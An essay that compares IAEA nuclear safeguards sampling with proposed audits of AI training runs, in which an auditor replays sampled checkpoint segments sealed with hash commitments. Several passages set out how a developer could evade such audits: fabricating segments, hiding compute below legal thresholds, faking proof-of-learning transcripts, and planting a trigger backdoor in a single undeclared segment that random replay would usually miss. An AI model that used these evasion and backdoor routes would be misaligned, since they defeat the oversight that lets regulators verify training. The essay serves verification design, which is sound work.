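# Attributes sampling in IAEA nuclear safeguards as a model for auditing AI training runs

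## How inspectors check a declaration, in nuclear plants and in training runs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Its inspections and evaluations are called safeguards. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept them. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors and for bombs, so banning the material outright would end civil nuclear power. The agency instead lets states keep the material, requires them to account for it, and checks their accounts.

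A plant may hold far more containers than a visiting team could measure, so inspectors measure a random selection. In attributes sampling, the simplest version, they judge each selected item only as defective or not. The number of items they select depends on how large a loss they must be able to detect and with what probability.

Since 2023 a small group of researchers has proposed nuclear verification as a model for international agreements on AI. In one of their proposals, which resembles attributes sampling, a developer declares how it trained a model, and an auditor re-runs a few segments of the training to check whether they produce the declared results.

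### What the inspectors are looking for

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists three aims for states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard agreement for treaty members without nuclear weapons. The first is to detect any diversion of declared material at declared facilities, meaning its removal for weapons or for unknown purposes. The second is to detect undeclared production or processing at those facilities. For example, an operator might secretly put uranium targets in a declared reactor to make plutonium. The third is to detect undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. The agency offers credible assurance rather than certainty, and relies on the risk of early detection to deter states.

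Inspectors use random sampling to detect diversion, but it can't reveal a secret plant because they draw the sample from the operator's list. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts how Iraq nearly made nuclear weapons in undeclared facilities in the early 1990s, after which the IAEA negotiated the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

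### One drum, from ledger to scale

When a drum of uranium dioxide powder arrives at a plant that makes reactor fuel, the operator weighs it and establishes how much of the powder is uranium, and how much of the uranium is the fissile isotope uranium-235. The operator then records the drum's identification, the quantities in grams and the readings they came from in the plant's accounts. Every entry belongs to what the IAEA calls a material balance area, a part of the plant with boundaries at which the operator can measure each transfer in and out. The amount that should be in the area, called the book inventory, is the last full count plus everything that has come in since, minus everything that has gone out.

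Typically once a year, the operator counts its inventory and produces an itemised list, in which the drum is one line. The state's nuclear authority sends the IAEA its own accounting reports, which include a listing of the same inventory. Inspectors therefore receive the operator's figures by two routes, and they reconcile the two versions before measuring.

A dishonest state can put false numbers into both. Baker argues that the duty to report is still useful because it forces a cheat to tell a much more detailed lie, and detailed lies sometimes contradict each other. His example is Syria, which the IAEA judged had very likely tried to build a secret reactor. Syria said it had bought large amounts of barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration.

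Inspectors arrive during or soon after the operator's count. They sort the list into strata, groups of items with similar material in similar containers, and draw items at random from each stratum. If the drum is drawn, an inspector finds it. Much of the work after that is simple. Baker mentions counting, using tape measures, and tipping cans to test their weight. To detect subtler falsification, inspectors use scales and radiation detectors, and send small samples of powder to a laboratory.

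The inspector then subtracts the measured value from the declared one. If the operator declared 100 kilograms and the inspector's scale gives 99.8, the difference is 0.2 percent of the declared value. If ordinary error in the two measurements could not produce that difference, the IAEA counts the drum as a defect. A defect can be a drum that someone has emptied or, if the instruments are precise enough to detect it, one from which someone has taken a few percent. It is a reason to investigate, not yet a finding of guilt. According to Baker, the agency first asks the state for an explanation and may repeat measurements or have a process line stopped for a recount.

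### A training run cut into items

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, describes how a comparable check on AI training might work. For this purpose, a neural network is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. In each training step, the computer takes a batch of data, calculates how far the network's output is from what it should be, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A large run repeats this step thousands or millions of times, on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, over weeks or months. The optimizer, the part of the program that decides the size of each shift, usually uses running averages from earlier steps, called the optimizer state, as well as the current batch.

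At regular intervals during training, the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer state. The steps between consecutive checkpoints form a segment, which corresponds to the drum in a nuclear inspection. To replay a segment, an auditor loads the checkpoint at its start, runs the same batches in the same order through the same code, and compares the resulting weights with the checkpoint the developer declared for the end. The auditor needs the optimizer state because the replay would otherwise immediately diverge from the original run. Since each checkpoint includes it, the auditor can replay segment 700 without replaying the 699 before it. Sampling depends on this, because otherwise checking any late segment would mean repeating all the training before it.

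Shavit proposes that the developer declare a training transcript. It contains whatever is needed to reproduce the run (in practice its code, settings and the random seed that fixes its random choices), the training data, and the saved checkpoints. The data must be in the exact order in which the run used them, since another order leads to different weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the amount of computation follows from the design of the model and the data. An auditor can therefore calculate it without relying on the developer's word, and compare it with what the developer's chips could have done in the time.

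Few developers would give such a transcript to an outsider. In Shavit's scheme, they submit only cryptographic fingerprints of it, which prevent later changes, and open the actual files in a computing cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection.

The auditor could check thoroughly by repeating the whole training run, but that would take as much computing as the original. Even then, small irregularities in the hardware make two honest repetitions of the same steps drift apart, so the auditor has to accept weights that differ within some tolerance, much as the inspector accepts the 99.8 kilograms.

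The replay procedure comes from proof of learning, a method Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to let a model's owner show that it had done the training. Other researchers have since found ways to fake transcripts that pass the original test. An audit faces a harder opponent, because a developer that cheats has the true transcript and may be willing to pay for a second run's worth of computing to construct a false one. Shavit left a provably secure version to future work, and two years later Baker and colleagues still listed detecting such fakes as an open problem.

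### Why a few checks can be enough

Nuclear inspectors and training-run auditors both check a random sample and leave most of the items unexamined. This can work because a cheat has to choose which items to falsify without knowing which ones will be sampled.

Suppose a plant lists 100 drums and the operator has emptied ten of them. An inspector who opens 20 drums at random has a 90 percent chance of finding at least one empty drum. Opening 40 raises the chance to 99.6 percent, so the second 20 checks add much less than the first 20. The total number of drums hardly matters if the share of empty ones stays the same. With 1,000 drums, 100 of them empty, 20 checks still succeed 88 percent of the time.

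All of this depends on the operator needing to falsify ten drums. If one were enough, 20 checks would find it one time in five. For nuclear material, there is some reason to expect many falsified items, because a weapon takes a certain amount of material (the IAEA's approximate figure for each kind is called the significant quantity) and each container holds a limited amount. AI training has no agreed equivalent of that quantity. According to Baker and colleagues, an auditor could verify a rule covering 90 percent of a large model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule using very little computing.

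Larger training runs take fewer inspections to catch in Shavit's scheme, which samples chips first and then segments. Each chip occasionally logs a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and a single chip with a fingerprint from a forbidden run is enough to expose that run. Shavit wanted a 90 percent chance of catching such a run within 30 days of its end. For a developer with 100,000 chips, that takes about 24,300 chip inspections a year if the forbidden run is the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but only 60 if the run uses about 400 times as much computation.

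### Two ways to be wrong

Inspectors can miss a cheat or accuse an honest party. Statisticians write α for the probability of a false alarm and β for the probability of missing a cheat, so the detection probability is 1−β.

Inspectors can miss cheating because their sample contains no falsified items, or because they measure a falsified item with an instrument too imprecise to reveal the problem. Drawing a larger sample makes the first failure less likely but does much less to prevent the second.

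False alarms come from honest error. The IAEA generally sets α, the probability of a false alarm, to a small value such as 1 percent, because someone has to investigate every alarm. The risk still adds up over many checks. If each check of an honestly declared drum carried an independent 1 percent risk of a false alarm, 20 checks would carry an 18 percent risk of at least one. A wider tolerance lowers α, but it also gives a cheat more room and so raises β, the probability of missing one. An auditor who replays training segments faces the same tradeoff with less data. The IAEA can estimate honest error from paired measurements that operators and inspectors have accumulated over many inspections, while an auditor of training runs would start without such records.

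### Where the comparison comes from

Shavit and Baker both drew the comparison in 2023, in papers that cite each other. It appealed to Shavit because both technologies are dual-use. Centrifuges that produce reactor fuel can also produce weapons uranium if they are rearranged and run for longer, and identical chips can train harmless or harmful models. He estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor ten million chips worldwide for training runs of about 10^25 arithmetic operations. The IAEA employed 280 inspectors in 2021. His estimate assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, and the number of inspectors needed grows with the world's stock of chips.

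Baker compared the verification of nonproliferation treaties, of arms limits between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), and of nuclear test bans. He found no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind, though there were only a few known attempts at serious violation. The IAEA's older system, built around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Baker sees real similarities with AI, since both involve well-resourced adversaries, secrets that need protection, and nationwide inventories of dual-use goods. He also expects states to accept less cost and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, as long as they give its risks a lower priority. He concludes that with enough preparation, above all the development of chip inspection methods that protect the owner's secrets, the foreseeable difficulties would be no greater than those nuclear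 arms control has already handled.

The 2025 study by Baker and colleagues started from an IAEA framework. In their version, an inspectorate has to establish whether the declared uses of computing are what the developer claims, whether the known data centres have done anything else, and whether hidden data centres exist. These tasks closely match the IAEA's three aims. They also observe that a cheat will pick the route least likely to be detected, so the whole system is about as good as its weakest check. A flawless sample of declared segments would be worth little if the developer could train in a data centre that nobody watches. They caution that nuclear inspectors had decades to refine their methods, while many of the technologies for AI do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

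*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a more basic doubt. It argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can validate against objective standards, while AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they occur. Research into the inner workings of neural networks, it adds, has not yet produced evidence that experts would universally accept. This objection is hard to answer when an audit tries to judge what a model might do, but it has less force against replay. An auditor who replays a segment checks whether a declared stretch of computation produces the weights the developer claims, not whether the model is dangerous. The auditor measures the distance between two sets of weights, and another auditor with the same files can repeat the measurement. Auditors still lack an objective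 standard for judging the result, because there is no agreed figure for how far apart two honest results may be.

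## How much cheating the inspection must be able to find

The number of drums an inspector must sample depends on the goal quantity, M, which is the amount of missing material that inspectors must be able to detect, and on the detection probability, 1−β. Neither value can be derived from statistics. For nuclear material, M is based on estimates of how much a bomb needs, and 1−β on a judgement about how much inspection effort is reasonable.

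### The significant quantities

The usual goal is one significant quantity. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms for plutonium. It is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, in which at least a fifth of the uranium is that isotope, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for low enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further before it could build a weapon. These amounts are larger than critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction, because they allow for the material a state unavoidably loses when it converts its stock to metal and shapes the parts.

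The approach dates from 1977, when an advisory group of technical experts gave the IAEA numerical goals for how much missing material inspections should detect, how quickly and with what probability, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005). The experts called the goals provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not requirements. Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, also found the figure for low enriched uranium odd. A state with 375 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent enrichment holds one significant quantity, but enriching that stock to weapons grade would give it about 80 kilograms, which is three significant quantities.

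The goal also has a time limit, because inspectors should notice a loss before the state has turned the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates this conversion time by pessimistically assuming that the state has already built the plants it needs, practised on substitute materials, and assembled and tested every other part of the weapon. The time limits below come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary. The agency could allow longer ones in a state where it had concluded there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

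| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Time limit for detection (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

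An annual count can reveal a protracted diversion, in which the operator removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over the year. It may come far too late to catch an abrupt diversion, in which the operator removes the whole amount at once, so inspectors also make interim visits. In practice the agency gives more weight to the quantity goal than to the time limit, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2017). If the agency misses either goal, that is not in itself evidence that a state has diverted material.

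Cochran found the one-month limit puzzling because it is longer than the conversion time it should match. He thought 7 to 10 days was a reasonable estimate of the conversion time for metal, since by his reckoning Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Even with a limit that short, he argued, a state would finish the conversion before the IAEA's staff could report to its board and the board to the UN Security Council. He added that limited resources and resistance from member states made inspections less frequent than the goals required. For separated plutonium, the time limit can therefore help to deter a state that fears discovery, but it leaves almost no time to stop one that goes ahead.

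### How likely detection has to be

In 2001 the IAEA used two detection probabilities, 90 percent for "high" and 20 percent for "low". Its 2022 glossary adds a medium level of 50 percent. In one of the glossary's examples, inspectors count items of fresh reactor fuel, then check enough of them to have a 50 percent chance of finding a gross defect, which is an item missing all or most of its material.

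A 20 percent chance of detection per visit is a stronger deterrent when inspections are repeated. A drum that the operator has emptied stays empty unless someone refills it, so inspectors who return and draw a fresh sample get another chance to find the loss. Five visits at 20 percent each give a 67 percent chance of finding it at least once. Repeated visits help much less where the material could be in a weapon within weeks than where conversion would take most of a year.

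All three levels are planning figures for the sample alone, so inspectors with imprecise instruments achieve less.

### The dispute over eight kilograms

In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, Cochran and Paine (1995) called the significant quantities technically indefensible. They asked the IAEA to cut them about eightfold, to 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

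The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kilograms of plutonium and exploded with the force of 20,000 tons of chemical explosive. Cochran and Paine calculated that the same 1945 design with only 3 kilograms would still have produced a 1,000-ton blast, enough to severely damage about 40 city blocks. In 1951 the United States tested one device with roughly 1 to 2 kilograms of plutonium and another with 5 to 6 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and each yielded about 1,000 tons. American regulators already applied their strictest security rules to 2 kilograms of plutonium. Cochran and Paine also argued that the inspection goal should be well below the amount in one bomb, since a state could take material from several places at once.

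The head of the IAEA's safeguards department replied that the agency had reviewed the values repeatedly. He said it had considered the physics, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspections, and each time had found too little reason to change the values. He added that inspectors have some chance of noticing any loss, even one below 8 kilograms. But an IAEA spokesman told *The Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that the figures were too high, that its member states set them, and that lower ones could easily double the $68 million it spent on inspections each year.

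Suppose a store holds 100 containers, each with 1 kilogram of plutonium. Under the IAEA's sample-size formula, inspectors must check 26 containers to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kilograms, and 90 containers to have the same chance of detecting the loss of 1 kilogram. Checking 26 containers could also reveal a single empty one, but the chance is only 26 percent. The concern about cost is fair, since aiming to detect a 1-kilogram loss would more than triple the number of checks in this store.

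Experts outside the agency disagreed about how far to lower the figure. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government on nuclear arms, wanted at most 4 kilograms. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, opposed announcing a lower figure because it was not clear that terrorists could do what skilled designers can. His objection is weaker for safeguards, because the IAEA guards against states, some of which have advanced nuclear industries. The physics evidently allows a range of defensible figures, and member states have kept to the high end partly because a higher figure makes inspections cheaper.

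### Planning state by state

Between 1988 and 1995 the IAEA drew up its Safeguards Criteria, which specified what checks inspectors should make at each type of facility, how often, and how thoroughly. The Criteria took no account of differences between states, on the premise that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon.

The agency has since moved towards a separate plan for each state. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2024) traces this change from facility-level inspection, through an intermediate system from about 2000, to the state-level concept, which was introduced in 2004 and grew out of the discovery of hidden nuclear programmes. Planners now work out the routes by which a state could obtain one significant quantity of weapons-usable metal. They then set targets along those routes, such as a required probability of detecting the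 diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. They consider six factors, including the state's nuclear industry, the quality of its accounting and its cooperation with inspectors.

The 8-kilogram figure has therefore stayed the same for every state, while the detection probability and the time limit can differ by state and by route. Where the IAEA has no such plan for a state, it still relies mainly on the Criteria.

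### Choosing a goal for a training run

An auditor of training runs could choose a detection probability in the same way, based on how much replaying is practical, and could require a higher one for some developers than for others. The goal quantity is harder to choose because it is not obvious what to measure.

The simplest way to set the amount of cheating an inspection must be able to find is as a share of the run. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of segments that the developer never computed. If that share is s, then k randomly drawn segments include at least one uncomputed segment with probability 1−(1−s)^k. If s is 10 percent, replaying 29 segments gives a 95 percent chance of including one. The auditor does not need to know how big the run is, but the same share can amount to very different quantities of computing. Ten percent of a run of 10^24 arithmetic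 operations is 10^23, while ten percent of a run of 10^26 is 10^25, the size of the entire runs that Shavit wanted inspectors to look for.

Setting the goal as an absolute number of operations is closer to the IAEA's use of kilograms. If a developer fabricates part of a declared run, the chips that part would have needed are free to train something else, unless the fabrication also took a lot of computing. The freed operations correspond to the missing plutonium. With a goal of 10^25 operations, the auditor needs 29 replays for a declared run of 10^26 but 299 for one of 10^27, where 10^25 is only 1 percent of the total. In Shavit's scheme, larger runs were easier to catch because the run itself was the violation. Here the declared run is legal, and a fabricated part of a given size is harder to find in a larger run.

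The auditor could also set the goal as an amount of undeclared data, text that the developer trained on but left out of the transcript. This suits rules about what a model may learn, where the amount of computing matters little, but the undeclared training may be a very small part of the run. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training a model with a trillion weights on a billion undeclared tokens, roughly ten thousand books, would therefore take about 6 × 10^21 operations. If a run of 10^26 operations were divided into 1,000 equal segments, all of the undeclared training would fit into 6 percent of one segment.

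AI training has no conversion time on which to base a time limit. A developer can copy and use a finished model at once, so a limit modelled on the nuclear one would expire when training ended. Shavit's target of 30 days after the end of a run would be too late by that standard. An auditor who wants to give warning before the model exists has to replay segments during training.

### Legal thresholds as goal quantities

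Existing laws set thresholds in training operations, and these are obvious candidates for M. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the resulting duties have applied since August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, uses 10^26, as does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

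These thresholds were designed to determine which models and developers fall under the rules, not how much falsification an audit must detect. An auditor could still use them for one kind of cheating, in which a developer fabricates part of a training run to free computing for another model. Fabricating a tenth of a 10^26 FLOP run would free enough to train a model at the EU threshold, so 10^25 FLOP would be a sensible M.

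The same figure works badly when a developer understates its run to stay below the threshold. If it declares 9 × 10^24 operations, hiding a little over 10^24 is enough to escape the duties. If it declares 9.9 × 10^24, hiding a little over 10^23 is enough. The amount of cheating that matters therefore depends on the declaration, whereas 8 kilograms of plutonium matter whatever else is in the store.

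A model can also be powerful without crossing a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds that all of them count training compute and none attaches a duty to inference, the computing a model uses when it answers. It estimates that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 in one that reasons at greater length or samples many answers. Developers can also start from a smaller pre-trained model or reuse parts of existing ones. If 10^24 operations were enough, a plan designed to detect 10^25 missing operations would be much too coarse, because its 29 replays would have only a 25 percent chance of revealing that 10^24 were missing from a run of 10^26.

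### Kilograms add up, segments may not

A state that takes 1 kilogram of plutonium from each of eight drums has as much as a state that empties one 8-kilogram drum. Inspectors can therefore divide M by the average content of an item to find the smallest number of items the operator must have falsified to take that much, and they calculate their sample size from that number.

Freed computing adds up in the same way. A developer that fabricates a tenth of a run saves about the same amount whichever segments it picks. But tampering with the model might take only one segment. To plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger such as an odd phrase, the developer could train on examples of the trigger in that segment, leave them out of the declaration, and run everything else honestly. Replaying any later segment would reveal nothing wrong, because it would start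 from the altered weights and proceed correctly from there.

In a run of 1,000 segments, an auditor who replays 29 has a 2.9 percent chance of including the one altered segment. For a 90 percent chance, the auditor would have to replay 900. A larger M would bring the number of replays back down to a practical level, but the auditor would have to accept that the audit will usually miss a backdoor of this kind.

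How much training a lasting backdoor needs has to be determined by experiment, and later honest training might weaken the backdoor. If it does, a cheat would do better to plant the backdoor near the end, and an auditor could respond by always replaying the last segments instead of selecting them at random. If backdoors survive long stretches of further training, the cheat can use any segment, and always replaying the last ones achieves little. Random replay is therefore much better at finding large amounts of fabricated computing than at ruling out a small change to the model.

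### A goal that shrinks every year

Cochran and Paine thought the IAEA had chosen the wrong amount of plutonium, but the amount needed for a bomb was not changing much. By their account, American designers already knew by the early 1950s how to build bombs with very little material. In AI, however, the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling as researchers find more efficient training methods.

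Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale of capability, then related a model's capability C to the number of operations F in its training by the formula C = k log F + b. The coefficient k measures how much additional computing raises capability, and b measures the quality of the training methods.

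To estimate k separately, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because each family was trained with a single recipe at several sizes, so its models differed in computing but not in method. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The estimate ranges from no fall at all to a factor of 50 a year, and most of this uncertainty comes from k. The LLaMA 3.1 family had a k of only 0.12, which implies a factor of about 20, and the researchers could not explain why it differed from the other two families. When they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, they got a factor of 9, with a range from 3 to 40. They also lacked the data to test whether methods improve equally fast at every scale of computing, so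 they assumed that they do. Other estimates do not narrow the range much. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites figures from 3 to 60.

Suppose an auditor starts with a goal of 10^25 operations and lowers it every year to keep pace with better methods. The declared run stays at 10^26 operations, divided into a very large number of equal segments, and the auditor wants a 95 percent chance of drawing a fabricated one. The first audit takes 29 replays. The number needed in later years depends almost entirely on which estimate of how fast methods improve is right.

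| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Replays after one year | Replays after two years | Goal after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 29 | 10^25 |
| Factor of 3 | 89 | 269 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Factor of 6 | 179 | 1,077 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Factor of 50 | 1,497 | about 75,000 | 4 × 10^21 |

An audit agreement would thus need a quick way to revise M. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of being able to pause AI development, treats compute as an indirect but objective proxy for risk and proposes that regulators recalibrate their thresholds with tests of what models can do. It cites the EU, where the European Commission can change the threshold without a full vote of Parliament. The nuclear record is discouraging. The IAEA's member states preferred to keep the figures for plutonium and uranium unchanged, partly because of the cost, and members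 of a training audit agreement would have to accept a stricter and more expensive goal every year or two.

Lowering M also helps only with monitored runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, with methods improving by a factor of about 3 a year, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. Monitoring would therefore have to cover smaller and smaller clusters over time, or a great many from the start. In the extreme case that *The Closing Window* considers, someone could train a dangerous model on one consumer graphics card, and controlling AI through computing would probably be infeasible.

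An agreement might slow this decline by limiting the computing available for research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need computing to develop and test better methods, so restricting it may also slow improvement. An agreement that only checked whether developers had declared their training runs honestly would leave them free to keep making runs cheaper.

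## Fixing the list of items before the sample is drawn

An inspector who opens 20 of 100 drums at random has a 90 percent chance of catching an operator who has emptied ten. This holds only if the list of drums is complete, nobody moves or refills a drum during the visit, and the operator cannot guess which 20 the inspector will open. An operator who knows the 20 in advance will empty ten of the others, and the chance of detection falls to zero. A larger sample does little to solve these problems, so inspectors need other methods to protect the list and the draw.

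### Counting drums and re-adding the books

The IAEA (1982), in a statistical manual for its inspectors, separates full checks from checks on a sample. Inspectors re-add every stratum's subtotal and the overall sums, and they reconcile all of the plant's figures with the state's reports. They check a random sample of single entries, for example to see whether the uranium declared for one drum follows from the original readings. They count the items either in full or as part of that sample. They also test sampled items with a simple instrument, such as a meter that shows whether a drum holds uranium of roughly the declared enrichment.

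Sampling is a bad way to check a total. Suppose a store holds 99 drums of 100 kilograms each, and the operator lists all 99 correctly but gives the total as 10,000 kilograms. An inspector could weigh every drum and find no defect, although 100 kilograms are missing. Adding up the column again takes very little time and is certain to reveal the error.

Counting takes almost as little work. If the list has 100 lines and the store has 99 drums, the inspector knows something is wrong before opening any of them. An operator who removes a drum therefore has to leave something in its place, such as an empty drum, which the inspector can then find by sampling. A full count also reveals a drum that is in the store but not on the list. An inspector who samples from the list can never draw that drum.

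These checks don't help if the operator removed the material before presenting its stock to the inspectors. In the manual's words, "Material not made available for inspection is clearly not safeguarded." If an operator removes 100 units from a stock of 1,000 and declares only the remaining 900, every later figure can match what is in the store. Evidence of the removal has to come from outside the plant. According to its 2022 glossary, the IAEA matches the shipments that one plant reports with the receipts that another reports, including those across borders. To hide a delivery by leaving it off its books, an operator therefore also needs a false report from the sender.

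### Showing the same container twice

Suppose two stores in one country each list 50 containers, and the state has secretly removed eight from the first. Before inspectors visit the first store, the state trucks in eight containers from the second, and it returns them before the inspectors reach the second store. The inspectors find 50 full containers at each store, even if they measure every one.

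The IAEA calls this borrowing and counters it by inspecting both places at the same time or within a short period. Longer notice makes borrowing easier. For routine inspections under the standard agreement, the agency gives at least 24 hours' notice at facilities with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week elsewhere. It may also carry out some of these inspections, chosen at random, without notice.

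At plants that make reactor fuel, inspectors can use random visits at short notice instead of simultaneous ones. The operator continually files its operating data in what the agency calls a mailbox, without knowing when inspectors will come. When they arrive, the operator has already declared what should be on site and has little time to fetch anything missing.

An operator can use the same trick within one building by moving drums from a room the inspectors have finished checking to one they have not yet entered. Inspectors use seals and cameras during the count to avoid verifying the same item twice.

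Inspectors also have to keep the operator from predicting which items will be drawn. The glossary distinguishes random sampling, which gives every item the same chance of selection, from systematic sampling, which takes, for example, every fifth item. An operator who learns where such a systematic sample starts knows which four-fifths of the drums won't be checked and can empty those. The 1982 manual explains how to draw a random sample with a printed table of random numbers, a pocket calculator or a computer.

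### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

Inspectors need to know that an item they measured on an earlier visit is still the same item and that nobody has opened it since. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. It lets inspectors rely on the old measurement instead of repeating it.

A seal joins the movable parts of an enclosure, such as a container and its lid, so that nobody can reach the contents without opening the seal or breaking the enclosure. Some seals close a wire loop and carry a unique number and surface pattern. Electronic seals monitor a loop of optical fibre and log every opening and closing. Inspectors must examine the enclosure and the loop as well as the seal, because someone could cut a hole in the container and leave the seal intact. Cameras and radiation detectors monitor places where material has to move.

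Some reactors now run for 18 months between refuellings, so in some years inspectors cannot see the fuel in the core during their annual check. In those years they rely on the seal they placed after the previous check, and measure the fuel when the operator next opens the reactor.

Inspectors can also seal material they have not yet measured, which the agency calls "freezing" it. The operator then cannot refill drums overnight after learning which ones the inspectors plan to open in the morning.

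A broken seal does not prove that anyone has taken material, because seals also break by accident. Inspectors find out whether any is missing by measuring the contents again. Where that would be difficult, they normally apply two containment or surveillance measures from the start. These procedures depend on inspectors being able to get back to the material.

### Iran since June 2025

They could not do so in Iran. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA had been inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily, as The Business Times reported in *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, but it stopped when the attacks began and had decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors.

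The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile is 9,874.9 kilograms on the day the attacks began, according to its report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (4 June 2026). Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched to up to 60 percent, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that. At 60 percent, the 440.9 kilograms would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

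Iran let inspectors back into some undamaged facilities in late 2025, including the Bushehr nuclear power plant and a research reactor in Tehran, as Castanet reported in *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). Iran ended the agreement underlying these inspections that November. The IAEA stopped its inspections again after new American and Israeli attacks began in February 2026. It inspected Bushehr in early June 2026 but had no access to any other declared site during the period its report covers.

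Satellite images are a poor substitute for inspection. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The images could not show what was in the vehicles. The agency asked to check the tunnels, and Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections impossible.

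Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never visited. They had planned to go on 13 June 2025. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

In a report of 13 November 2026, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi wrote that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier. He could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, but he did not find that it had. The uranium may still be in the tunnels.

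Even if inspectors returned to Iran tomorrow, they could not use a random sample to check whether Iran had accounted for all its material. Iran must give the agency a special report on the location and condition of that material. Suppose it listed 400 kilograms of its uranium enriched to 60 percent and said the bombing had made the other 40.9 kilograms unrecoverable. Inspectors could measure every container on the list without learning whether that explanation was true. They would need to recover the missing material or find physical evidence of what happened to it.

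### Sealing a training run

A developer can rewrite a computer file without leaving a visible trace, so an auditor of training runs needs a digital seal. The commitment is that seal, a fingerprint of the file that the developer hands over in advance. A hash function calculates the fingerprint, which is typically 32 bytes long, from a file of any size. Changing a single weight gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

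SciCheck, which Nguyen and colleagues designed for verifying scientific work, uses a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, to seal many segments at once. The developer calculates a fingerprint for each segment, joins the fingerprints in pairs, calculates a new fingerprint for each pair, and repeats the pairing until only one fingerprint, the root, is left. For 1,000 segments, this takes ten rounds.

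Each segment's files are its starting checkpoint, a list of the batches used and the weights at the end. If the auditor later draws segment 700, the developer hands over its files and the ten neighbouring fingerprints needed to recalculate the path to the root. If the result matches the recorded root, the files are the ones the developer originally committed. The developer records a new root on a shared ledger after every epoch, or pass through the training data. A large language model may be trained on most of its data only once, so its developer would need to record roots more often.

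The developer can still fabricate a checkpoint and commit to it, just as an operator can let inspectors seal a drum of sand. The root only prevents the developer from replacing the fake checkpoint later. The auditor has to replay the segment to discover that the checkpoint is fake.

The auditor can make some checks on the whole run without replaying any training. It can count the committed segments and compare the number of training steps in them with the declared total. The batch lists are tiny compared with the checkpoints, so the developer could open all of them, and the auditor could check that together they cover the declared data. These checks would be the equivalent of a nuclear inspector counting the drums and re-adding the facility's books.

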